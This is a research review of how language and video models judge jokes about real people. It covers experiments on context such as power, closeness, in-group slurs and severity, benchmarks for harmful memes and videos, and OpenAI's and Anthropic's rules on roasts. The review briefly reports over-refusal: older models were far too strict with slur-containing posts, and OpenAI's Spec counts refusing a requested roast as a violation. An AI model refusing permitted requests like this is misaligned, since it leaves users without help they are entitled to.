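Kim and colleagues varied group identity and rank, but people also respond to many other facts about a joke. For most of these facts, no published experiment seems to have tested a model on the same joke with only that fact changed.

| Variable | Has anyone varied it for models? | Do models match people? |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Yes, through labels such as "lawyer" or "boss" | Partly, but no study compares the size of the shifts |
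| Teller belongs to the mocked group | Yes, with requests for jokes and with posts containing slurs | In direction, but older models were far too strict |
| Closeness | Yes, but mostly outside humor | Partly; some models use it badly |
| Self-mockery by a particular person | Not with a fixed joke | Unknown |
| Severity of the event | Not with a fixed joke | Unknown |
| Time since the event | No | Unknown |
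| Fame of the target | No | Unknown |
| Consent of the target | No | Unknown |
| Culture of the audience | Not with a fixed joke | Unknown |

### Power

In a smaller experiment with 100 jokes, Kim and colleagues combined wealth with gender. Claude was more likely to judge a joke malicious when a wealthy woman told it to a poor man than when he told it to her, a difference of 0.31 on their scale. GPT-4o's difference was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. Wealth seems to have affected Claude's judgments more than gender did. People may weigh the two similarly, but no human experiment in the earlier sections tested this combination.

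Other evidence suggests that information about rank sometimes helps models little. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) tested whether models can detect mock politeness, which is speech that sounds courteous but attacks or pressures someone. The usual prompt included a scene's dialogue and a list of each character's name, rank and personality. The model Gemma-31B answered 65.7 percent of questions correctly with the list and 66.2 percent without it. The scores of two smaller models also changed by a point or less.

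The dialogue may have already revealed who outranked whom, making the list redundant. Expert commentary on the scenes raised Gemma's score to 85.2 percent, so the model had plenty of room to improve. Swapping two characters' ranks while keeping their words the same would better test whether a model takes rank into account.

### Closeness

A remark between family members can mean different things depending on their history. Shen, Yerukola and colleagues (2025), in *Words Like Knives*, give the example of a mother who tells her daughter to spend more time at home. The mother could be grieving or trying to control her daughter. The researchers took 120 simulated conversations between friends, relatives or partners and wrote two backstories for each, one that made a character look sympathetic and one that made the same character look worse.

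The backstories clearly affected the 91 people who rated the conversations. When the backstory was unflattering, they had much less sympathy for the character, whom they rated a more problematic communicator by 0.55 standard deviations. The effect on ratings of individual remarks was smaller, at 0.23 standard deviations.

The researchers then asked GPT-4o, LLaMA-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro to identify the problematic remarks. They scored the answers from 0 to 100 using F1, which penalizes missed remarks and false alarms. Adding an unflattering backstory lowered LLaMA-4's score from 52.8 to 37.4 and Gemini's from 45.3 to 37.4, while GPT-4o's rose slightly, from 43.0 to 45.6. The sympathetic backstories made little difference to the scores. Two of the three models therefore matched people's judgments less closely when given information that had changed those judgments.

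The models also overestimated how good a remark would make the listener feel. People who tease make the same kind of error about their targets, so a model with this bias would tend to judge a joke as its teller does. The remarks came from arguments rather than jokes, and the raters were onlookers who had read about the relationships, so the bias could be larger or smaller for teasing.

Sauter and Schirmer's dilemmas test another kind of closeness. A typical change is to replace hostages with the model's "own family" and ask whether it would kill a kidnapper to save them. Nearly all the models became more willing to break a moral rule when someone close was in danger, as people did. But closeness shifted people's answers most, by 12 percentage points, while most models shifted more when the prompt spelled out the consequences of the choice.

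A model's average shift can also be similar to people's even when the two disagree about individual cases. Across the 20 dilemmas that people answered, Claude Sonnet 4.5's shifts for closeness correlated at only 0.09 with people's. With so few dilemmas, a correlation below about 0.45 could easily be chance, so this estimate is imprecise. Still, models that agreed with people more often on the original dilemmas did not reliably shift as people did. GPT-4o Mini agreed with people on 65 percent of the original dilemmas and OpenHermes, an older model, on 35 percent, but OpenHermes's shifts matched people's better for two of the three kinds of context. High agreement with offence ratings would therefore be weak evidence that a model responds to context as people do.

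Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. When they made small changes in wording that greatly changed the meaning of a question, the models' answers diverged from people's. This happened even with CENTAUR, a model trained on answers from psychology experiments.

### Jokes about one's own group

Like people, the language models Kim and colleagues tested were more accepting of jokes about the teller's own group. Naming a fat person as the teller lowered refusals of jokes about fat people by 45 points for GPT-4o and DeepSeek, and by more than 30 for Claude and Gemini. Refusals of jokes about White people fell similarly when the teller was White. This last result complicates Kim and colleagues' conclusion that the models encode fixed social hierarchies. If the models were merely stricter with privileged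 tellers, they would not refuse fewer of those tellers' jokes about their own group. They must be responding at least partly to the relation between teller and target.

Posts that contain slurs provide a stricter test because people have judged them too. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) adapted 109 posts by non-binary authors and inserted different slurs. Six transgender or non-binary annotators judged 15.5 percent of the posts harmful if the author belonged to the group that the slur names, and 82.4 percent if the author did not. This context shift of about 67 points is partly a result of the instructions, because the annotators' definition of harm included nine criteria that applied only to authors from outside the group.

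The models received the same definition but applied it poorly. When the prompt said that the author belonged to the group, the annotators found harm in only 18 percent of the posts that LLaMA 2 flagged, barely more than the 15.5 percent expected from flagging posts at random. Adding four worked examples raised LLaMA 2's figure to 40 percent.

Dorn and colleagues also found that the choice of slur explained at most 5 percent of the variation in the annotators' labels, but at least 19 percent of the variation in each language model's scores when the prompt did not mention the author. This is direct evidence that the models relied on a surface cue, though they relied on it less when the prompt gave more context. These models are very old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

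A system that sees only the text has to infer who wrote it. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) compared scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer, with the judgments of 21 people from groups that have reclaimed slurs. For two of the three slurs, the scores were closer to the judgments people made when they assumed an outsider had written the post. Whether the author aimed the slur at themselves was among the factors most closely linked to whether people would report the post.

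None of this evidence quite covers Pettifer telling the joke about her own fall. Kim and colleagues included self-deprecating jokes, and the listeners Claude imagined reacted better to them than to aggressive jokes (2.7 versus 1.8 out of 5). But the two groups contained different jokes, so the wording may explain the gap. An experiment on self-mockery would have to give a model the same joke told by Pettifer and by her rival.

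### Severity, time and fame

Benign violation theory predicts that jokes about tragedies get funnier with time while jokes about mishaps get less funny, but nobody seems to have tested whether a model's ratings show this pattern. A model might instead apply the saying that comedy is tragedy plus time to every joke, in which case it would also rate the joke about Pettifer's lost shoe higher as time passes.

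Judging how time and fame affect a joke also requires knowledge. A model can't tell whether a joke comes too soon unless it recognizes the event and knows how long ago it happened. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (Loakman, Thorne and Lin, 2025) tested part of this ability by asking eight models to explain 600 jokes. A quarter were topical jokes that depend on knowing about real people, organizations or events, such as one about Tesla cars and Elon Musk. GPT-4o did best, but no model could reliably explain every type of joke. Models left out important details more often than they got facts wrong.

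Newer models probably recognize more public figures, which would make it easier for them to take fame into account. But recognizing people doesn't show that a model treats mockery of the famous as more acceptable. A model probably wouldn't recognize someone like Pettifer, so the prompt would have to say whether she is a national politician, a town councillor or a private person. No published study seems to have varied that description while keeping the joke the same.

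*Not All Jokes Land* (Shafiei and Saffari, 2025) provides the closest evidence on severity. Five models sorted 304 workplace jokes into four levels, from wholesome to offensive. They were generally most accurate on wholesome jokes and much less accurate on offensive ones. For example, human annotators considered a joke comparing deadlines in an Italian office to speed limits on a Sicilian road offensive to Italians, but Qwen and Llama labeled it neutral. Because each joke had only one setting, the results do not show whether the models would judge the same joke differently after a more serious event.

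### Consent and culture

No model in these experiments was told that the target had agreed to a joke. Saying that two people are friends only hints at permission. A prompt could add that Pettifer had read the joke and asked her friend to use it in a speech. Most people would presumably then judge the joke more leniently, though the earlier experiments on people did not isolate the effect of consent either.

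There is almost as little evidence on culture. Shafiei and Saffari's jokes include national stereotypes, but each has a single label from a small group of male annotators, so the labels can't show how audiences in different countries would disagree. Kim and colleagues swapped the Chinese and American identities of people in the joke, but didn't vary the culture of the audience judging it. A more useful test would be whether a model can predict the difference that Cao and colleagues found between Chinese and American students when the same joke was about a friend or a stranger.

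### More context can increase disagreement

*"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) found that giving models more context moved their judgments of online comments further from people's. The experiment compared how people and models label a reply with and without the comment it answers. The table gives a risk ratio, which is how many times as likely a reply is to be labeled toxic when the comment above it is toxic.

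| Who labeled the reply | Reply alone | With the comment above it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2.48 | 3.36 |
| Haiku | 1.46 | 1.24 |
| Qwen | 1.70 | 0.98 |
| Gemma | 1.67 | 1.28 |

Seeing the earlier comment strengthened the link for people and weakened it for all three models. The models apparently rated a toxic reply as milder when it appeared beside another toxic comment. People may be wrong, since reading something nasty could make them judge the next comment too harshly. Either way, the models would predict people's reactions poorly. If the rival posts the Pettifer joke beneath a string of insults about her, the whole thread could make a model's verdict more lenient and human readers' verdicts stricter.

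## What can video models detect in memes and clips that mock people?

A video-understanding model has to infer from pictures and sound what a written prompt could state, and it often receives only part of the clip.

### What a clip adds to a written joke

Suppose the rival posts a twelve-second clip. Pettifer steps backwards off the stage and lands on her wrist. Someone off camera makes the joke in a slow, flat voice, and people laugh. The fall then repeats in slow motion, with circus music and the caption "Closer to the voters".

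The teller's voice may show whether they are being affectionate or unkind, though targets often misread such signals. *When Models Hear What They Expect* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which listeners recognized sarcasm from the voice alone, sometimes before the speaker reached a sarcastic word. The most reliable cue was length, since sarcastic remarks tend to last longer. Pitch is less reliable because some studies of English found that sarcastic speakers lower their pitch, and others found that they raise it.

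Faces and laughter are also ambiguous. If Pettifer laughs as she lies on the floor, she may find the fall funny or be covering her embarrassment. The audience may be laughing at her, or out of relief that she is moving.

Whoever edited the clip added the slow motion and the music, which can turn a record of an accident into mockery without a word. Editing can also hide how serious an event was. If the clip ends before it shows her injured wrist, viewers may mistake a painful injury for a harmless tumble. The clip could also be AI-generated, so viewers can't be sure that she fell.

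### How a clip reaches a model

Pipal, Vogel and Wack (2026), in *What Does the Model See?*, describe a model's verdict on a video as

Ŷ = f(R(X)),

where X is the original video, R is the procedure that turns it into input, and f is the model. Two researchers can give the same model the same clip and the same question and still get different verdicts, because they chose a different R.

| What the model receives | What can get lost |
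|---|---|
| A transcript of the speech | The picture, the music, the caption and most of the tone |
| A transcript and the on-screen text | The picture, the music and most of the tone |
| Sixteen still frames, with the sound supplied separately | Anything between the frames, and which sound goes with which picture |
| A video file that the model samples for itself | Anything between the sampled frames |
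| A description that the model writes before judging | Whatever the description leaves out |

Sixteen frames spread over Pettifer's twelve seconds would be less than a second apart and would probably catch her expression. Over two minutes, they would be more than seven seconds apart and could easily miss a wince.

Pipal and colleagues compared extracted words, pictures and sound as inputs to six openly available models, using German news clips from TikTok, 400 videos that people had labeled for hate, and 650 sitcom clips that people had labeled for sarcasm. No input was best in every case. For hate, pictures and sound never scored more than 0.02 higher than the extracted words, on a scale from 0 to 1. Either the words were enough to identify most of the hate, or the models made little use of the pictures and sound.

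When the models were given frames and sound but no transcript, removing the sound lowered the hate scores of all six models by 0.10 to 0.21 and the sarcasm scores of three of them by 0.07 to 0.16. Removing the sound also removed the spoken words, so these drops show that the models relied on speech but are only weak evidence that they used tone of voice.

Some models also fail to detect obvious sounds. When researchers asked two Gemma models directly whether recordings contained music, the models detected it in at most 2 percent of them. Human coders had found music in 72 percent of the full videos. The models received only the first 30 seconds, so some music may have started later, but that can hardly explain such a large difference. The circus music in Pettifer's clip would probably not change either model's verdict.

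Models given both words and pictures usually did no better than when given only the more useful of the two. They made different mistakes with each, so picking the better of the two answers every time would typically have raised scores by 0.07.

Pictures seem to matter more when the humor itself is visual. *Can Language Models Laugh at YouTube Short-form Videos?* (2023) used 10,136 funny clips and found that GPT-3.5's explanations got about as much worse without the visual information as without the speech. *v-Hub* (2025) is a harder test, built from nearly wordless clips, including scenes from silent films. The published version, *v-HUB* (Shi, 2026), reports that models struggled to understand the humor from the pictures alone and did better with sound.

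### Harmful jokes in three media

Judging whether a funny clip is harmful is different from understanding it. *Harm or Humor* (Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can judge harm, using 3,000 written jokes, 6,005 memes and 1,202 videos. The material is in English and Arabic. The videos average 14 seconds and include 352 "universal" clips that need no language.

Seven volunteers independently judged each item as safe or harmful, and the majority vote determined the label. They also divided harmful items into explicit ones, which are obviously offensive, and implicit ones, which take inference or cultural knowledge to understand. In one implicit example, a man says his wife is like treasure because finding her takes a map and a shovel. The joke contains no offensive words, and the listener has to infer that he has buried her.

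GPT-5.2 had the highest accuracy on text in both languages and on English memes. The table shows its results alongside the accuracy of always choosing the more common label.

| Material | Accuracy (%) | Implicit harm detected (%) | Explicit harm detected (%) | Accuracy of a constant answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 90.3 | 87.9 | 90.4 | 54.2 |
| Arabic text | 83.4 | 71.9 | 85.6 | 54.6 |
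| English memes | 74.7 | 49.7 | 88.5 | 61.8 |
| Arabic memes | 60.6 | 42.0 | 47.4 | 66.5 |

The model did well on written jokes. It still caught most of the explicit harm in English memes, but missed half of the implicit harm. On Arabic memes, it was less accurate than a program that always answers "harmful". Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on the Arabic memes, at 70.2 percent.

Different prompts may explain part of the drop from text to images. The text prompt asked whether a joke contained anything sensitive, offensive, inappropriate or harmful. The meme prompt didn't mention sensitive content and listed examples such as hate, graphic violence and an intent to demean. A model that followed both prompts could flag a joke in writing but not the same joke as a meme.

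Implicit harm isn't always harder for models to detect. Both Gemini models caught more implicit than explicit harm in English text. High detection rates can be misleading on their own. ALLaM, a model designed for Arabic, caught 92 percent of the implicitly harmful Arabic jokes and 98 percent of the explicit ones, but its overall accuracy was only 55.8 percent, which implies that it also labeled about three-quarters of the safe jokes harmful.

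### Always answering "harmful" would win

The most accurate model on the videos, GPT-5 Pro, scored 69.4 percent, lower than the 86.3 percent a program would score by calling every clip harmful. Of the 1,202 videos, 843 are implicitly harmful, 194 are explicitly harmful and 165 are safe.

The published F1 scores have the same problem. The formula is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of harmful clips that the model catches, FP the number of safe clips that it condemns, and FN the number of harmful clips that it misses. Sharshar and colleagues call their score macro-F1, which should average the results for harmful and safe clips. Their numbers, however, closely match F1 for harmful clips alone. On that measure, always answering "harmful" would score 92.6 percent, while GPT-5 Pro scored 80.2.

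A program that removed every joke would catch all the harmful clips but be useless to a moderator, so it is more informative to measure separately how many harmful clips a model catches and how many safe clips it lets through. The published results omit the second figure, but it can be calculated. Gemini 3 Pro classified 797 clips correctly, and its detection rates imply that 660 of these were harmful. The other 137 were safe, so it let through 137 of the 165 safe clips, or 83 percent.

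| Model | Accuracy (%) | Implicit harm detected (%) | Explicit harm detected (%) | Safe clips let through (%, calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 69.4 | 61.2 | 73.8 | Impossible (see below) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.8 | 66.7 | 76.1 | 64 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3 | 62.4 | 68.9 | 83 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 48.2 | 46.9 | 41.2 | 63 |
| GPT-4o | 45.7 | 41.8 | 36.5 | 76 |
| VideoChat | 42.1 | 40.5 | 19.3 | 77 |
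| Always "harmful" | 86.3 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

For GPT-5 Pro, the same calculation gives 175 correct verdicts on 165 safe clips. Either at least one of the model's published figures is wrong or the researchers calculated them differently, so its narrow lead means little.

Gemini 3 Pro can separate harmful clips from safe ones to a useful extent, which the accuracy figures alone would not show. Its rates of correct answers on harmful and safe clips average about 73 percent, whereas giving every clip the same answer would average 50. Sharshar and colleagues treat it as a step backwards from Gemini 2.5 Pro because it missed more harm, but it looks better in the last column. It caught about 64 percent of harmful clips, compared with 68 percent for the older model, and wrongly flagged far fewer safe ones.

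Sharshar and colleagues counted an answer as "harmful" if the provider's filter blocked it. They suggest that this contributed to Gemini 3 Pro's lower scores, but the filter blocked only six of its 1,202 video answers. Counting blocked answers as "harmful" would also have been right more often than wrong, since most of the clips are harmful.

The missing sound could matter more, because GPT-5 Pro received only the pictures, while the annotators also heard the audio. Gemini 2.5 Pro had higher F1 scores than GPT-5 Pro on the English and Arabic clips, where speech often matters, and a lower score on the universal ones. We would expect this pattern if sound helped, but the models differ in many other ways. Testing one model with and without the audio would be much more informative.

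### What does "harmful" mean here?

Sharshar and colleagues define harmful humor in two ways. In one passage, a joke is harmful if it uses a sensitive theme to demean or target someone. In the annotation guideline, it is harmful if it includes a sexual, violent, racial, religious or similar theme "capable of causing discomfort". Under the guideline, a disabled comedian's affectionate joke about her own wheelchair could count as harmful.

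Their examples of GPT-5.2's errors show how much the choice of definition matters. One is a mild pun about a penis having its "ups and downs", which the annotators labeled harmful because of the innuendo. GPT-5.2 detected the innuendo but labeled the joke harmless because it demeaned nobody. That label is correct under the first definition but not the second.

Two other errors are more clearly the model's fault. It called a pun about "fat computers" eating megabytes harmful, apparently relying on the word "fat" as a surface cue. It also misunderstood a joke that alluded to sex with a goat, describing it as harmless wordplay. A single accuracy score combines these errors with disagreements about what harm means.

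The annotators agreed closely about the videos, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This suggests that they applied the rule consistently, but it doesn't show that other audiences would agree with them. All seven are native Arabic speakers, and five live in the Middle East or North Africa, so an English meme could easily strike its intended audience differently. Each item also has only one label, regardless of who posts it or who sees it.

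The benchmark is also of little use for studying mockery of identifiable people. To protect privacy, Sharshar and colleagues removed personal details such as real names and left out material that appeared to reveal private individuals, which excludes many cases like Pettifer's. The rival's clip has no slur, sexual content or religious theme, so annotators who followed the guideline might well have called it safe. The benchmark measures how well models detect sensitive content in jokes, including implied content, so a high score would not show that a model can tell when a joke hurts someone.

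### Questions about clips already known to be harmful

*HARMVIDEOBENCH* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests what models understand about videos already known to be harmful. It has 4,137 multiple-choice questions, three for each of its 1,379 videos. For each video, one question is about evidence that anyone can see or hear, one is about what the clip means, and one requires knowledge from outside the clip.

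For the rival's clip, the first question could be what happens to the woman on the stage, the second how the music and slow motion present her, and the third why the caption would appeal to people who want her off the council. A model could answer the first two from the clip, but it would need some background on local politics to answer the third.

Wu and colleagues tested 19 models. The table shows three of the best-known and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a small model the researchers later trained. Random guessing would score about 25 percent.

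| Who answered | Visible evidence (%) | Meaning within the clip (%) | Knowledge beyond the clip (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained annotators | 98.9 | 97.5 | 96.2 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 84.6 | 65.8 | 82.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.4 | 83.4 | 63.9 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.7 | 82.9 | 63.2 | 80.3 |
| Small Qwen model | 73.3 | 63.7 | 48.1 | 61.7 |
| Small model after training | 93.5 | 83.0 | 64.8 | 80.5 |
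| Full method without retrieval | 96.0 | 85.4 | 66.8 | 82.7 |
| Full method | 96.7 | 86.4 | 70.1 | 84.4 |

All the models did worst on questions that required outside knowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro was about 3 points behind people on questions about visible evidence but 30 points behind on questions that required outside knowledge. The human scores come from four trained annotators who knew the benchmark's rules, so ordinary viewers might do worse. But the annotators did almost as well on outside-knowledge questions as on visible-evidence ones, while the models did much worse.

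The full method raised the small model's average from 61.7 to 84.4 percent. It checks whether a question needs outside context, retrieves relevant notes if so, and has the model identify what the clip shows before drawing wider conclusions. Most of the improvement came from training on the benchmark's own examples, which alone raised the average to 80.5 percent. Removing retrieval from the full method lowered the average by only 1.7 points, and the score on questions about outside knowledge by 3.3 points.

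The starting model was also the weakest of the 19. A "thinking" version of the same size, which reasons at length before answering, scored 76.7 percent without this training. The retrieved notes were unusually relevant because they came from explanations people wrote for the benchmark's training videos. A moderator looking at Pettifer's clip would have no such notes about her injury or the rival's plans for the council.

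Wu and colleagues also examined a sample of errors. After training alone, the small model most often left out necessary context (31.5 percent of its errors) or inferred a harm that the evidence did not support (28 percent). The second error would matter for the Pettifer clip too, because a model could recognize that the clip mocks her and then wrongly conclude that it encourages people to push politicians off stages.

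Because every video in the benchmark is harmful, these scores don't measure how often a model would label friendly teasing harmful. Only 137 of the videos are mainly about bullying or humiliation, so the averages mostly reflect performance on violence, hate, misinformation and other problems. A model could do well on those and still misjudge mockery.

### Why is everyone laughing?

Laughter could help a model tell teasing from humiliation if the model could identify the type of laughter. In *SMILE-Next*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 3,590 clips from sitcoms, talks, talk shows, movies and conversations. They asked models whether a clip would make people laugh, what kind of laughter it contained, and why people laughed.

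Their approach turns the video into text. Separate programs describe the speech, the sound of the voice, facial movements and the scene, and a language model reasons about the descriptions. After training, a version of Llama 3 identified the type of laughter correctly 84 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for the best model that processed the video directly. The language models had extra training designed for laughter, so the result doesn't show that written descriptions work better than video.

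The three types of laughter were mirthful, polite and satirical, and "satirical" included sarcastic, mocking and awkward laughter. If the crowd jeers and Pettifer gives an embarrassed laugh, both count as satirical, even though the embarrassed laugh may be a sign that the mockery hurts. A model could get a perfect score without learning to tell mocking laughter from embarrassed laughter.

GPT-4 drafted the explanations from the text descriptions, and people then watched the clips and corrected the drafts. They may have kept GPT-4's interpretation when it seemed plausible, so a model could score well partly by explaining laughter the way GPT-4 does.

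### Can models hear tone?

Audio models from 2025 were poor at recognizing emotion from the voice. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of actors saying neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" in happy, angry or frightened voices. From the sound alone, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, named the right emotion 34.9 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for random guessing.

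The models did even worse on sounds without words, such as laughs and sighs. None got more than 22.7 percent right, while always naming the most common emotion would have scored 32.6 percent. When words and tone conflicted, as in sarcasm, the best score was 42.6 percent, barely better than always giving the most common answer, which would have scored 39 percent.

Later evidence suggests that models respond to tone, but often to the wrong features. Chen, Wei and colleagues gave models lines from sitcoms and Chinese stand-up comedy, with and without sound. Adding sound to the English transcripts reduced Qwen3-Omni's missed sarcasm by 7.5 percentage points, as a share of all lines, but increased its false alarms by 9.8 points. The sarcastic English lines tended to be longer and lower in pitch. The sincere lines that the models wrongly called sarcastic tended to have higher pitch and more pauses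 than other sincere lines.

To check whether pitch and pauses caused the errors, the researchers altered sincere lines that the models had judged correctly. In the English lines, they raised the pitch by 8.8 percent and lengthened the pauses by about half. The models then judged between 34 and 61 percent of these lines to be sarcastic, depending on the model and the kind of audio. Gemini 3 Flash was much less affected, changing at most 17 percent of its verdicts.

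Some of these new verdicts might be reasonable, since English listeners in earlier research also rated speech as more sarcastic when it was longer and its pitch had changed. The speakers had not meant to be sarcastic, but without human ratings of the altered recordings, we can't tell how many listeners would have made the same mistake. The result is still a concern for judging mockery, because a model could classify an excited friend who calls Pettifer's fall a "brilliant landing" as sarcastic and the rival's slow, low-pitched contempt as sincere.

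### Can models see that someone is hurt?

*Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers*, the test of mock politeness based on scenes from a Chinese palace drama, comes closest to testing whether models can read a target's discomfort. From text alone, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 79.6 percent on multiple-choice questions about what a particular listener privately concluded and 73.2 percent on similar questions about what the speaker really meant. It scored only 58.4 percent when it had to describe every listener's reaction in its own words, but another model graded those descriptions, so this score isn't directly comparable with the other two. A recent model can therefore often recognize how a listener takes an insult when the right answer is among the options, but it has more trouble describing the reactions unaided.

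In a separate experiment, the researchers added six frames from around the moment of the remark. As a control, they gave the model frames from a different scene. If a model were using the characters' faces, only frames from the correct scene should help.

The right frames helped no more than the wrong ones. After the researchers cropped out the subtitles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 62.5 percent of the questions correctly with either set. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 73.2 percent with the right frames and 75.6 percent with the wrong ones, a difference small enough to be chance. Both scores were slightly higher than with text alone, so without the wrong frames as a control, the pictures would have seemed to help.

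The researchers then tried frames from two to ten seconds after the remark, when listeners would be reacting, and asked another model to describe every visible expression before answering. The advantage of the right frames was still at most about one percentage point, which could also be chance. Sound helped slightly more. Adding the original audio raised one model's accuracy by 3.1 points, but left Gemini 2.5 Pro's unchanged and made no reliable difference to a third model's.

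These results are discouraging, but they may underestimate what models can do with an ordinary clip. The characters are courtiers who often have good reason to hide their feelings. Pettifer's face as she lands on her wrist would probably be easier to read. Nobody measured how much the frames would help a person. The experiments with pictures and sound also used older models than the text test did, and no comparable results seem to exist for GPT-6 Astra or other models from late 2026.

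Also, no one seems to have compared a video model's reading of a mocked person's face with that person's own account of how it felt. A drama's script describes what the characters feel, but an annotator who watches the real clip of Pettifer laughing on the floor has to guess what Pettifer felt, just as the model does.

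## What do models do when asked to make jokes about real people?

When someone asks a model for a joke about Councillor Pettifer, the model can write it, write something gentler or refuse. AI companies publish rules about which it should do. These rules give some idea of what the companies think matters about a joke and how much they leave to the model's judgment.

### Asking for a roast

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI (2025) tells them to avoid gratuitous abuse or negativity toward individuals unless a user explicitly asks for it and no other principle forbids it. In one example, a short, balding computer science professor asks for a roast. The model should joke about the professor's height and hair, and OpenAI counts a refusal as a violation. In another example, a user complains that a coworker types slowly.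 Mocking the coworker is a violation because the user didn't ask for a joke.

According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a model should generally roast a user who asks for it, because the policy against abuse is only a default. But users can't override the hard rules, which include a ban on demeaning people over traits such as race, gender, sexual orientation or disability. If a user asks for help taunting a schoolmate for being gay, the model should refuse and suggest ways to get laughs without putting anyone down.

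This ban has no stated exception for people who joke about themselves. If a disabled comedian asked for a roast about her wheelchair, most audiences would be lenient, but a model that applied the ban strictly would refuse. Its response would depend largely on whether it classifies an affectionate joke as one that "demeans" her.

The model also has to take the user's word about who they are. A bully could claim to be a short, balding professor and then send the jokes to a real one. OpenAI tells models not to write political persuasion tailored to a user, even on request, because anyone could pretend to be the person they want to manipulate. It apparently considers the same deception less serious when it's used to get a roast.

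The rule on abuse also does not require the target to make the request. Pettifer's friend and her rival could both explicitly tell a model to mock her fall, the friend for a birthday speech and the rival for a post. The model would have to use whatever else they happened to mention to tell them apart.

### The teller's purpose

OpenAI has separate rules for the people who use its models, and some depend on how a joke is used. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibits using its services for harassment, defamation or political campaigning. If the rival used ChatGPT to write the Pettifer joke for his election leaflets, he would break the campaigning rule however mild the joke was, but a resident who posted the same joke for fun would not.

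The intended audience can matter too. The 2025 Spec allowed political content about any politician for a broad audience, but not content designed to exploit the characteristics of a particular group. A model could therefore write jokes about Pettifer for the whole town, but not a set that used pensioners' fear of falling to turn them against her.

OpenAI also made an exception for material that users supply. If a moderator pastes in a demeaning joke and asks for a translation or a label, the model should help, even if it would refuse to write the joke, but it must not add anything harmful. This distinction is sensible because the joke already exists and the moderator may be trying to remove it.

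### What changed in 2026

OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. One of the values is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Those affected by a joke about Pettifer would presumably include her.

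The update also adds guidance on context, mostly about using conversations and memories to understand what the user wants. This could help a model recognize that the rival dislikes Pettifer, but it would be of little help in predicting how she would take the joke.

The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the position on roasts probably hasn't changed. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases. The older humor examples have the same weakness. Hardly anyone would object to roasting a willing professor or want to help taunt a gay pupil, and most jokes about real people fall between these two cases.

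### Anthropic's broader ban

Anthropic's written rules for users are stricter. Its *Usage Policy* prohibits using its products to "shame, humiliate, intimidate, bully, harass, or celebrate the suffering of individuals". The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, although Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications.

Taken literally, that sentence could forbid most roasts and almost any joke about a broken wrist, because it makes no exception for targets who have agreed. The policy also bars shaming people for their body size or shape, so the joke OpenAI wants its models to make about the professor's height might break Anthropic's rules. The policy exempts parody and satire only from its ban on impersonation, and only if the user clearly discloses them.

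Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, is more flexible. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh how severe and reversible a harm would be and whether the people at risk have consented to it. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character with OpenAI's reliance on rules for behavior.

The constitution also encourages Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message. Most people who want a joke about a colleague's fall are probably writing a card or a speech, while a few want to torment her. A model that reasoned this way might joke about the stage instead of her wrist, which would still suit a speech but be less useful for tormenting her.

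The table compares Anthropic's two documents with OpenAI's usage policies and its 2025 rules on abuse, hate and privacy.

| Fact about the joke | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The target asked for it | Outranks the default against abuse | Not in the usage policy; consent counts under the constitution |
| The target is a public figure | Affects which personal details a model may give | Candidates and officials have specific protection from undisclosed fakes |
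| It demeans a protected group | Banned, even on request | Promoting discrimination or hateful behavior is banned |
| The teller is campaigning | Banned | Restricted mainly if deceptive |
| How severe the event was | Not named | Celebrating suffering is banned; severity of harm counts under the constitution |
| How long ago it happened | Not named | Not named |
| How close the teller and target are | Not named | Not named |
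| It is clearly parody | Matters if a likeness could be mistaken for the real person | Exempt from the ban on impersonation |

Time and closeness both affect how people react to jokes, but neither company mentions them in these rules, perhaps because a model often has no way to know them. OpenAI acknowledges that its models rarely know a user's full situation or what will happen to their answers. A rule about friends would also be of limited use if any user could claim to be a friend.

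Meta's rules for posts on Facebook and Instagram come closer to what researchers have found about targets. Meta protects private individuals more than public figures, and it removes some kinds of insult only when the target reports them, because a report helps show that the person feels bullied. But these rules cover what people post, and a model has to write or refuse a joke before the target can report it. Google's 2024 policy for generative AI bans deceptive impersonation of anyone "living or dead" and allows exceptions for artistic purposes.

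### Do the models follow these rules?

Models may not follow the rule that they should roast the professor. OpenAI describes the Spec as a target, usually up to three months ahead of how its models behave, and warns that training can teach the wrong lesson. In OpenAI's own tests, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance with the Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) compared 16 models from six developers with the developers' own rules and found gaps of up to 20 percent. Neither evaluation was specifically about humor, where compliance could be better or worse.

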